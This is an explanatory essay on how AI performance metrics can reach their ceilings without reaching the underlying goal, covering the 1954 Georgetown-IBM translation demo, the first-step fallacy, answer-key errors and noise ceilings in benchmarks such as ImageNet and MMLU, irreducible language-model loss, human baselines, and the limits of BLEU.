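# Whether the top of a performance metric corresponds to the real goal of an AI method

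## What does it mean for a score to have a ceiling, and why might the goal lie elsewhere?

In artificial intelligence research, a metric is a rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number. Researchers use metrics to compare systems and track a method over time. They usually report progress as a rising score, such as a larger share of exam questions answered correctly, a higher chess rating, or a better mark on BLEU, which grades a machine translation by its overlap with human ones. The goal is the capability or outcome that the system's builders want from it. A system can reach the highest possible score and still be far from that goal. Researchers have argued about how to recognise such cases for about as long as the field has existed.

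A licensing authority wants drivers who do not crash. It cannot watch every applicant for ten years, so it sets a written test of fifty questions on the rules of the road and counts the correct answers. That count is a proxy, a metric that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Its ceiling, the best value it can take, is 50. If nearly every applicant comes to score 49 or 50, the test has reached saturation, meaning that it no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones or shows further learning. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The fifty questions may have high construct validity as a test of knowing the rules but low construct validity as a test of driving, since an applicant can get full marks without ever having driven.

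### The 1954 translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day. In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), the historian John Hutchins reconstructed how the program worked. IBM built it with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert ran the project and the linguist Paul Garvin wrote the rules.

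The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, with stems and endings counted separately. Each Russian item had at most two English equivalents and a few numerical codes. The rules compared the codes of neighbouring items to choose which equivalent to print and whether to swap the word order, without representing nouns, verbs or clauses. The Russian for "major general", for example, is *gyeneral mayor*. The dictionary gave *mayor* the code 110 and *gyeneral* the code 21. When the program reached a 110, it searched back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the pair in reverse. The stem *ugl-* was translated as "angle" with the ending *-a* and as "coal" with the ending *-ya*.

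Garvin and Dostert chose a little over sixty sentences. Most concerned organic chemistry ("Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes"), and about twenty dealt with other subjects, such as law, military affairs and a man named Vladimir who arrives late for work. None was a question or contained a negative or a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The dictionary held "is determined" as a single entry, so the program never had to work out a verb form. Hutchins concludes that the team had written entries and codes specifically for the occasion to handle the sentences outside chemistry.

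Nobody published a score that day, but a count of acceptable translations among the chosen sentences would have been at or near its ceiling. Dostert based his forecasts on roughly that impression. He told reporters that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be achieved in five years, perhaps three. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he guessed that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as one hundred rules, a seemingly manageable increase from six. That estimate holds only if sentences outside the sample resemble those inside it, and the team had picked the sample to suit the rules.

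Later events are a better guide than the forecasts. Georgetown received a large grant in 1956, but its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and gave up on extending it. Ten years later ALPAC, a committee that reviewed the field for its funders, observed that the 1954 output had needed no editing, while the output of later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins calls this comparison invalid because the 1954 program was a showcase for a handful of sentences and the later ones were full-scale systems. He is right. Judged by how little editing its output needed, Georgetown's work got worse during the years when its programs took on far more of the Russian language.

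### From "just the simplest ones" to the moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, and by 1960 he was the field's best-known critic. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes how early results had convinced many of his colleagues that a working system was close. They had quickly solved many problems, but these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

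A tally of this kind can greatly overstate progress. Suppose a task has a hundred problems, and ninety take a week each while the other ten take three years each. If researchers solve the easy ones first, then after ninety weeks the tally is 90%, but they have done only about 5% of the work. The tally is accurate, but it weights every problem equally, and people tend to start with the easy ones.

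Bar-Hillel's best-known example of a hard problem is a short passage, reprinted in Asia Times (2020), about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Grammar does not show which kind of pen is meant. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no computer could have such knowledge, and he thought this came close to proving that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable, then or ever.

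He later made the general point about early success more sharply in remarks on a June 1966 meeting, printed in the newsletter of an American association of AI researchers. He complained that people who had made a computer do something new tended to regard the remaining steps as a matter of technical skill. He thought that going from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little was a much smaller step than going from doing it a little to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the idea, which became known as the "first-step fallacy".

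Dreyfus had already used the image that usually accompanies this fallacy. In their 1963 anthology of AI research, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, that by this definition the first person to reach the top of a tree could claim "tangible progress" towards a flight to the moon. In a later version, which Dreyfus attributed to his brother Stuart, an engineer, the climber is a monkey. Melanie Mitchell quotes that version in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and credits the term for the fallacy to Bar-Hillel. She also quotes Dreyfus's later definition of the fallacy as the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

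Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus are often cited together, but their claims differ. Bar-Hillel's 1966 remark was that the steps lead the right way but each is harder than the last. Dreyfus raised that possibility too, comparing it to pushing an object towards the speed of light, where each gain in speed takes more effort. But he thought the evidence favoured a break in the path, as when someone tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree. Each branch brings the climber closer, but a hundred-metre tree covers only about one part in four million of the distance, and there are no more branches at the top. This differs from the driving test, whose scale ended before the goal, because height measures progress all the way to the moon and it is the method that stops short.

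### Critics who were wrong, and why early steps still count

Dreyfus rested his case partly on chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he argued that programs would stay weak because the number of possible continuations grows too fast to search. Two years later MacHack, an MIT program, beat Dreyfus himself. Seymour Papert of MIT answered him at length, including on chess, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's date was thirty years too early, but search did eventually produce a program that could beat the world champion, so in chess, at least, the early programs were steps toward that goal.

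Translation gave a more mixed result. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, wrote that the 1954 demonstration had proved nothing to the experts, which seems fair. He also called complete automation of translation "wholly utopian". That verdict held up for a long time, and Macklovitch (1996) supported it in a conference paper titled *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. But Bar-Hillel had also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's idea that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. In the appendix to his survey, Bar-Hillel (1960) called Weaver's argument a "fateful fallacy", and in the survey itself he advised against ever letting a machine choose a translation by frequency alone. As Popula's *Machine Translation* (2018) points out, Weaver's idea turned out to describe modern systems accurately,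 since they infer meaning from context after processing enormous collections of translated text.

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs he had examined but wrong about what computers could ever do. The Georgetown rules did not grow into a general translator, as the researchers who tried to extend them were the first to say, but that did not mean every approach would fail. Mitchell's own list of over-hasty "first steps" has also held up only in part. It includes Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a text generator that some people called a step toward general intelligence. OpenAI went on to build much more general systems by extending the work behind it, so calling GPT-3 a first step now looks reasonable.

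In 1954 the journalist Neil Macdonald compared the Georgetown program to the flight at Kitty Hawk. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 120 feet, about the height of a tall tree. Judged by distance alone, flying the aeroplane and climbing a tall tree would have looked equally promising. To tell which method would keep working as the task got harder, an observer had to look at the mechanism as well as the distance.

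A rising score is some evidence that a method will reach its goal, but how strong depends on how often a method that will eventually stall would produce the same rise. Suppose an observer gives a new method a 20% chance of reaching its goal, and expects a method that will get there to show early gains 95% of the time. If methods that will stall show the same gains 60% of the time, seeing those gains raises the chance to only 28%. If they show them 10% of the time, the chance rises to 70%. The 1954 sentences belong near the weak end of this range, because a program with codes written for particular sentences will translate those sentences whether or not the approach will eventually stall. Good output on sentences the team had never seen would have been much stronger evidence.

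### Three separate questions

These disputes mix up three questions, and a method can do well on one while failing another.

A program could reach the top of a scale of fluency and still mislead its readers. Bar-Hillel worried about research groups that were ready to settle for smooth, complete translations that were right about "95%" of the time, a slogan of the day that he did not take literally. At that rate, an article of two hundred sentences would have ten wrong ones, and the smoothness would hide which ten. Speed was no better as a measure of usefulness. In a deliberately rough calculation, Bar-Hillel supposed that a person takes two hours to translate a page that a machine finishes in a minute, and that a hundred scientists then read it, each taking six minutes over the human version or twelve over the machine's. The human route takes twelve hours of people's time in all, and the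 machine route takes twenty. If people start working towards the score itself, it also tends to become a less reliable measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Even a metric that marks each answer perfectly doesn't measure performance on cases the test leaves out. If a test covers a share *c* of the relevant cases, and a system gets a share *s* of the covered cases right, its success rate over all relevant cases lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). A system with full marks on a test that covers 60% of the cases could therefore have a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 100%. The Georgetown sample had no negatives, questions or second clauses, and covered a very small share of written Russian.

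The shape of a performance curve can depend on the scale as well as the system being measured. Suppose a learner driver takes a practice paper every week and scores 39, 41, 43 and 45 out of 50, where the pass mark is 43. The marks show steady progress, but the same results recorded only as passes and failures show no progress, then a sudden jump, then no progress again. Some weeks later the learner reaches 50 and the marks can't rise any further, although the learner may still be improving on the road.

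## What does a perfect score stand for?

A perfect score on a test with an answer key means that every answer matched the key. Usually those answers are also correct, because whoever wrote the key knew the answers. But keys sometimes contain mistakes, and then a system that answers every question correctly will score less than 100%. The score it would get is called the test's noise ceiling.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 94%. If a model scores 97%, at most 940 of its 970 marks can come from the sound questions, so it must have matched at least 30 of the wrong answers in the key. Knowing the subject better cannot produce that result. The model may have memorised the key because the test was in its training data, which researchers call contamination, or it may share a bias with the people who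 wrote the key. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with four options per question, random guessing would match only about 15 of the 60 wrong answers, and a model that matched just 30 would also need to get all 940 sound questions right.

Models with different error rates can score exactly at the ceiling. A model at 94% may have answered all 940 sound questions correctly, or it may have matched all 60 wrong answer keys and missed 60 of the sound questions, about one in sixteen.

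Ambiguous questions lower the ceiling less. If a question has two equally good answers and the key lists only one, a flawless system that can't tell which one the key lists will be marked correct half the time. If 100 of the sound questions were like this, the ceiling would fall from 94% to 89%.

A test's builders can estimate the highest meaningful score themselves. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking. A listener checked a sample of its labels, which draw on two sources, and found 99.3% correct where the sources agreed (62.3% of the test) and 93.5% where they did not. The weighted average is 97.1%, so a model that scored much higher would be matching errors in the labels. The estimate rests on one person listening to 197 clips, but the best model scored only 86%, so label errors were clearly not what limited its score.

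### Checking the answer keys

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often use software to choose which ones to check. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used collections of images, text and sound this way. They compared each label with a model's predictions, selected the most doubtful labels, and showed each of these (or a sample, for the two largest collections) to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the doubtful labels were errors by this standard. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the software did not flag.

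One of the ten was ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes that has been the standard test of image recognition for more than a decade. Northcutt and his colleagues found 2,916 errors in its 50,000 validation images, just under 6%. For a later audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the whole set from scratch, with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label. Some corrections took research. The team traced one photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled it a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost the same.

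The photographs had not changed between the two audits, but the second team looked harder and rewrote the class definitions, which it had to keep revising as annotators found new borderline cases. A noise ceiling is therefore an estimate that depends partly on what the auditors count as a mistake.

Some models have scored higher than they could by answering correctly alone. For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) made new labels by collecting candidates from a range of models and having five people judge each one. They compared models with an imagined "unbiased oracle", which knows every valid label for an image and picks one at random. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, both of which are ImageNet classes, so the oracle would match the original label only about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71%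 of the time because they had learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tends to use, a skill with no value outside ImageNet. A one-point gain on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the models compared, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half.

Volkov and colleagues published counts that let us repeat the invented test's arithmetic on a real model. Without the images that have no valid label, 48,114 remain, and the original label is valid for 43,964 of them, or 91.4%. A system that gave only valid labels could therefore score at most 91.4% against the original key. The best model in their comparison, EVA-02, scored 91.33%, which looks nearly perfect. But on the images whose original label is valid, EVA-02 gave a valid answer only about 97% of the time, so it earned at most about 42,570 marks there, and its score requires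 about 43,940. The other 1,370 or so must come from the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong, so EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on at least about a third of them.

With 1,000 classes, chance can't explain this. Some of the shared errors may be ones anybody would make, like the snake, and the annotators were not wildlife experts and will have made mistakes too. Still, EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's own labels, and the new labels raised its score by just 0.05 points. They raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, by 5.1 points, and the gap between the two shrank from about 19 points to 14. Northcutt and colleagues had earlier seen the same tendency in larger image models, which reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse on those images once people had corrected the labels.

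Auditors can also use the tendency to find bad keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 language models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They described each question with a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model agrees with the key is

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

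Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The modelled rate of agreement with the answer key starts at *c*, the rate from guessing, and levels off at *d*, the question's ceiling for an arbitrarily strong model. For a hard question with a correct key, *d* should be close to 1, because strong enough models answer it correctly. If the key is wrong, models tend to agree with it less as they get stronger. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if the second version fitted better.

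Land and Bikel flagged 874 questions, about 5%. A panel of strong models judged 81% of these to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the method can also flag a correctly labelled question when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, because a wrong answer key produces the same pattern.

Land and Bikel then looked for models that agreed with the flagged keys unusually often. One reward model, a type of model that grades other models' answers, agreed with the flagged keys on preference questions 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They treat this as a reason to inspect the model's training data, not as proof of contamination. That seems right, since a model can also pick up a benchmark's labelling habits from similar public data.

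MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and for several years it was the most quoted measure of language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 questions from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of questions in the whole test were faulty, but the rate varied widely between subjects. In the virology sample, 57% of questions were faulty. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it.

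A good test-taker can often guess what a badly worded question was meant to ask, so subtracting 6.49% from 100% does not give MMLU's ceiling. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in which a farm has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. They removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K problems they sampled, or about 9%, though elsewhere they put the error rate at 5%. Leading models were already scoring about 95% on GSM8K, so if the higher rate is right, they must have been earning marks on some faulty problems. Those marks are weaker evidence of memorisation than agreement with a plainly wrong answer key.

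### What bad keys do to comparisons

Bad answer keys often lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing the ranking. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of medical exam questions in which one AI model judged 612 keys without seeing the answers of the models under test. A second reviewer then tried to defend each of the 136 keys the model rejected, and 125 stayed rejected. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models under test by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between two of them.

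Gema and colleagues found much larger changes in MMLU's worst subjects. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to first after they removed the faulty questions. But only 43 questions were left, and a single question separated the models tied for first from those tied for fifth. The old ranking was certainly unreliable, and the new one isn't much more reliable.

Errors in an answer key can also make a model's score understate its ability. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the questions and, as a cross-check, had models attempt each one several times. The reviewers passed only 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and could not settle whether the remaining 689 were sound. With the revised versions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% on all the text-only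 questions, and from 14% to 52% on those whose wording or answer the reviewers had changed.

Hard tests are especially prone to this problem because few people can check the answer key, and a question with a wrong key can produce the same low scores as a very difficult one. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. Models helped identify faulty questions and propose repairs, which could have favoured answers that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions. With 28% of the questions still unsettled, nobody can say precisely what score a flawless system would get on the original exam.

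Some errors escape nearly all of these audits. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions that at least one leading model had missed, so they did not check a question if every model agreed with its wrong answer key. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic language models, used a similar method to remove 5.3% of 69,168 questions, including 18% of one medical benchmark. It notes that the method could not detect a fault in a question if every selected model's answer matched the key. The undetected faults are likely to include wrong keys that models have memorised.

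Wrong answer keys can also become an excuse for overlooking real failures. When models level off at around 95%, people tend to blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up fifteen such benchmarks and found that, on most of them, bad questions caused more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some failures were real. In one problem, a person with no spoon stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested in January 2025 took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

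### The lowest possible prediction error

Developers train language models to predict text, and the best possible score on this task is the lowest achievable loss. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text.

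The loss cannot reach zero, because the next token is partly unpredictable. The best anyone can do with a fair coin is to say "half" every time, and that costs 1 bit per toss forever. Text contains many such coin tosses. After the words "My sister's name is", even a perfect predictor can only spread its bets according to how common the names are. Researchers who study how the loss falls as models grow often describe it with the formula

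*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ,

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and *A* and *a* are constants. *E* is the irreducible part. It stands for what a predictor would still lose if it knew the true probability of every continuation. The second term is the avoidable part, which shrinks as the model grows.

Suppose *E* is 2 bits, *a* is 0.3, and a model with a billion parameters has a loss of 3 bits. Ten to the power 0.3 is about 2, so each tenfold increase in size halves the avoidable part of the loss. The loss falls to 2.5 bits at ten billion parameters and 2.25 at a hundred billion, approaching 2 but never reaching it. Researchers can't observe *E* directly, so they infer it by fitting the curve to models they have already trained, and extending such a curve has its own problems.

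The value of *E* depends on the text and does not correspond to a level of ability, so a model that reaches it does not necessarily understand everything. A collection of random digits has a high *E*, which a very simple program reaches by giving each digit a probability of one tenth. Standard legal forms have a low *E* because so much of their wording is fixed.

The distance between a model's loss and the floor, *E*, also doesn't show what the model still can't do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and a model that can't solve these problems loses 5 extra bits on each of those tokens. Its average loss rises by only 0.0005 bits per token. A model could be that close to *E* without ever solving one of the problems, while another model could be further away because it knew less about how common different surnames are.

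A predictor that reached *E* would be extremely capable in some ways, since it would need the right odds for the next line of every proof and every diagnosis in the text. But it would be predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If the writers get a certain kind of sum wrong one time in ten, the perfect predictor gives the wrong answers a probability of 10%, and a model that always gave the correct answer would have a worse loss.

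People are surprisingly bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with about a thousandth as many parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people spent roughly five hours each making more than 500 guesses, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%.

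Part of the gap came from the software's unfamiliar way of splitting words into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, although that filter also removed many of the rare names on which models have an advantage. In a second experiment, meant to get closer to what the loss measures, participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. By this measure people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. This result is less certain, because participants had to choose from eleven fixed percentages and some found the scoring confusing.

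GPT-2 was better than people at predicting the next token, but it could not write as coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one good continuation, while a predictor must assign probabilities to all of them, including many that depend on details no reader would care about. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that the models may have done better because they can store more general knowledge than people, and notes that a good predictor might still plan poorly. Models passed the human baseline on next-token prediction years before they could do most of what people wanted from them.

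### Whose score is the human baseline?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Unlike full marks or a noise ceiling, it does not limit what a model can score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes reaching this baseline from saturation, because a test on which models have reached human level may still separate better models from worse ones. In chess, the best human is well below perfect play, and programs kept improving long after they had passed the world champion.

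The baseline can also change a lot depending on how researchers measure it. Before the experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, a 2020 presentation had put people well ahead of GPT-3 at prediction, with perplexities of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options a predictor is choosing between. The human figure was extrapolated without asking people to predict anything. An earlier study had collected ratings of how human various sentences seemed, fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models, and extended it far beyond them to estimate where people would fall.

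ImageNet's human baseline came mostly from one person. The competition's organisers reported in 2015 that a volunteer who had practised on 500 images got 5.1% of 1,500 test images wrong, where an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses matched the label. A second volunteer, who had practised on only 100, got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. The 5.1% figure became the standard for "human-level" performance on ImageNet. If the organisers had tested only the second volunteer, models would have reached human level sooner. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes asking untrained people to choose among all 1,000 classes as infeasible. The volunteers' answers, like the models', were marked against ImageNet's faulty labels, so some of their errors were probably correct answers.

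Later language tests measured human performance with more people, but often had them answer fewer questions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten. For most tasks, people had answered a random sample of only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about six points either way, so that lead could easily be due to sampling error.

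The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. For most SuperGLUE tasks they took a majority vote, but for the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they averaged individual scores and got 80%. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the choice between voting and averaging could still make more difference than several years of progress in the models.

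Pay and time varied just as widely. Workers earned about $23.75 an hour on some tasks and $3.60 on another, a reading test on which systems later beat them. In SQuAD, readers mark the words in a passage that answer a question, and the researchers advised people to do five questions in two minutes. For the first version, they treated one person's selection as the human answer and compared it with the other people's selections. This "human performance" score partly measures how often two hurried people mark exactly the same words, and a system can learn the usual way of marking them from thousands of examples.

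The answer keys also had errors, which probably lowered human scores more than system scores. In one SuperGLUE question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader will give both the same answer and lose a mark, while a system trained on similar data may have learned whatever pattern produced the key.

Declerck and colleagues argue that the comparisons were too uneven to show whether people or the systems were better. They recommend that researchers train and pay participants properly, and publish each participant's answers along with information about who they were. They add that Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov to earn its reputation, whereas a language system could become "superhuman" by beating the average score of anonymous workers who had little reason to try hard.

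## What did rising BLEU scores show about machine translation?

A good translator can render almost any sentence in several ways, so a translation test can't have an ordinary answer key. For decades researchers paid people to rate the output, which was slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed a cheap substitute in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. A program compares a system's output with one or more human translations and calculates a score between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn complained that within a few years researchers were routinely citing higher BLEU scores in conference papers as evidence of better translation, without printing a single translated sentence.

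### How the score works

The calculation uses n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four, the program calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would get a perfect score for single words against any reference that contains "the".

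The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, *p*₁ to *p*₄, by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. Finally it applies a brevity penalty, since a very short output can consist entirely of matching words. If the reference has *r* words and the output has *c*, the score is

BLEU = min(1, *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*)) · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4).

If the reference is "the cat did not sit on the mat", the fragment "sit on the mat" has four perfect shares, but it is half as long, so the penalty cuts its score to *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. The table shows the calculation for two complete sentences, ignoring capital letters. One reverses the meaning of the reference, and the other is an acceptable paraphrase.

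| | "The cat did sit on the mat" | "The mat had no cat sitting on it" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Pairs | 5 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| Runs of three | 3 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.87 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0 |

If a translation leaves out "not", only the few n-grams that span the gap fail to match the reference. The paraphrase shares four words and one two-word sequence with the reference, but no three-word sequence. BLEU multiplies the precisions for each sequence length, so a single zero makes the score zero.

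Papineni and his colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, so judging it on a single example is partly unfair. The program adds up the matches from all the sentences before calculating the shares, so one unlucky paraphrase doesn't reduce the score to zero. But pooling doesn't solve the problem with "not". If a test had 1,000 sentences like this one, and a system copied 900 references exactly but dropped "not" from the other 100, it would score 0.96 while reversing the meaning of a tenth of the sentences.

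### Copying the reference

With one reference per sentence, a system gets BLEU's maximum score of 1 by reproducing the reference, but good human translators choose their own wording. Papineni and his colleagues reported that a human translator scored 0.35 on about 500 sentences of news with four references, and 0.26 with two. Even a flawless translator's score would depend on the number of references and on how closely the translator's habits resemble those of the people who wrote them. A system that approached 1 would have learned to guess one person's wording, much as the image models in the last section learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

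Real systems score in the middle of the scale, where very different outputs can get the same score. BLEU accounts for word order only through n-grams that match the reference. Callison-Burch and his co-authors pointed out that you can therefore cut an output wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair, and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. An output of *k* words with *b* matching pairs can be arranged in at least (*k* − *b*)! ways. Their example, a clumsy but readable sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane, has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, so it has at least 8!, or 40,320, arrangements. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane". For some sentences in the same evaluation, the number was above 10⁷³. The number falls as an output gets closer to the reference and reaches 1 for an exact copy, but even a good translator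 would rarely reproduce the reference exactly.

### How well BLEU agreed with people

Nobody would choose the shuffled sentence, and translation systems were not designed to produce such sentences. BLEU could still be useful if higher scores went with better translations among the systems' real outputs. The 2002 paper supported this with a comparison of five Chinese–English translation systems, and later evaluations by the US standards agency NIST mostly agreed.

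In the 2005 NIST evaluation, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues measured the agreement between BLEU and human ratings with *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for. For ratings of how much of the meaning came through, *R*² was 0.14 with all seven entries and 0.87 without the one that judges ranked first. For ratings of fluency, it was 0.002 with all seven and 0.74 without that entry.

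That entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. In one sentence, they wrote that an Iranian politician "will not attend" a conference. The reference had "would boycott", so their wording earned no credit under BLEU. Another entry's output matched about as many n-grams but didn't convey that he was staying away. The judges gave the edited version 5 and 4 out of 5 for meaning and the other output 3 and 2. The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same translated texts, and most of their builders had tuned them to raise BLEU.

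To check that human editing was not the only cause, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with statistical systems that translated from French. They weakened one statistical system by training it on one sixty-fourth of the data, which brought its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran much higher than the weakened system even though the two had nearly equal BLEU scores.

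An outlier can also make a metric look more accurate than it is. If five systems are about equally good and a sixth is much worse, almost any metric will rank the sixth last, which is enough to produce a high correlation with human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that this had often happened in evaluations of metrics. Once they removed the outliers, agreement with human ratings was often much weaker. They also looked at pairs of systems with similar scores, which is the comparison that matters when a researcher claims an improvement. A lead of one or two BLEU points, which papers regularly reported, matched a significant difference in human ratings only about half the time. Some of those gains could have come from differences in how the scores were calculated. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post had shown that switching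 between common ways of splitting text into words and punctuation could change a score by up to 1.8 points.

All these comparisons assume that the human ratings are correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, the field's annual competition. Professional translators who could see the whole document marked each error in English–German and Chinese–English translations by type and severity, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In their version, the penalty was 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 0.1 for most punctuation errors.

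The professionals ranked the systems differently from WMT's mostly non-expert raters. They clearly preferred human translations, including some that the earlier raters had placed below machine output. Some newer automatic metrics, built on neural networks, agreed with the professionals better than the earlier raters did. BLEU's weak agreement with the old ratings was therefore partly due to flaws in those ratings, but BLEU also agreed weakly with the professionals.

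### What BLEU was good for

Callison-Burch and colleagues thought BLEU was still suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system, for comparing systems that work in similar ways, and, until someone found a better metric, for automatic tuning. The NIST figures support this view, since an *R*² of 0.87 among six similar systems is good for a test that costs almost nothing. A team that tries twenty versions of a system in a week can't hire translators to read the output of them all. If two versions make the same kinds of mistakes, BLEU's faults affect both about equally and largely cancel out when the team compares them.

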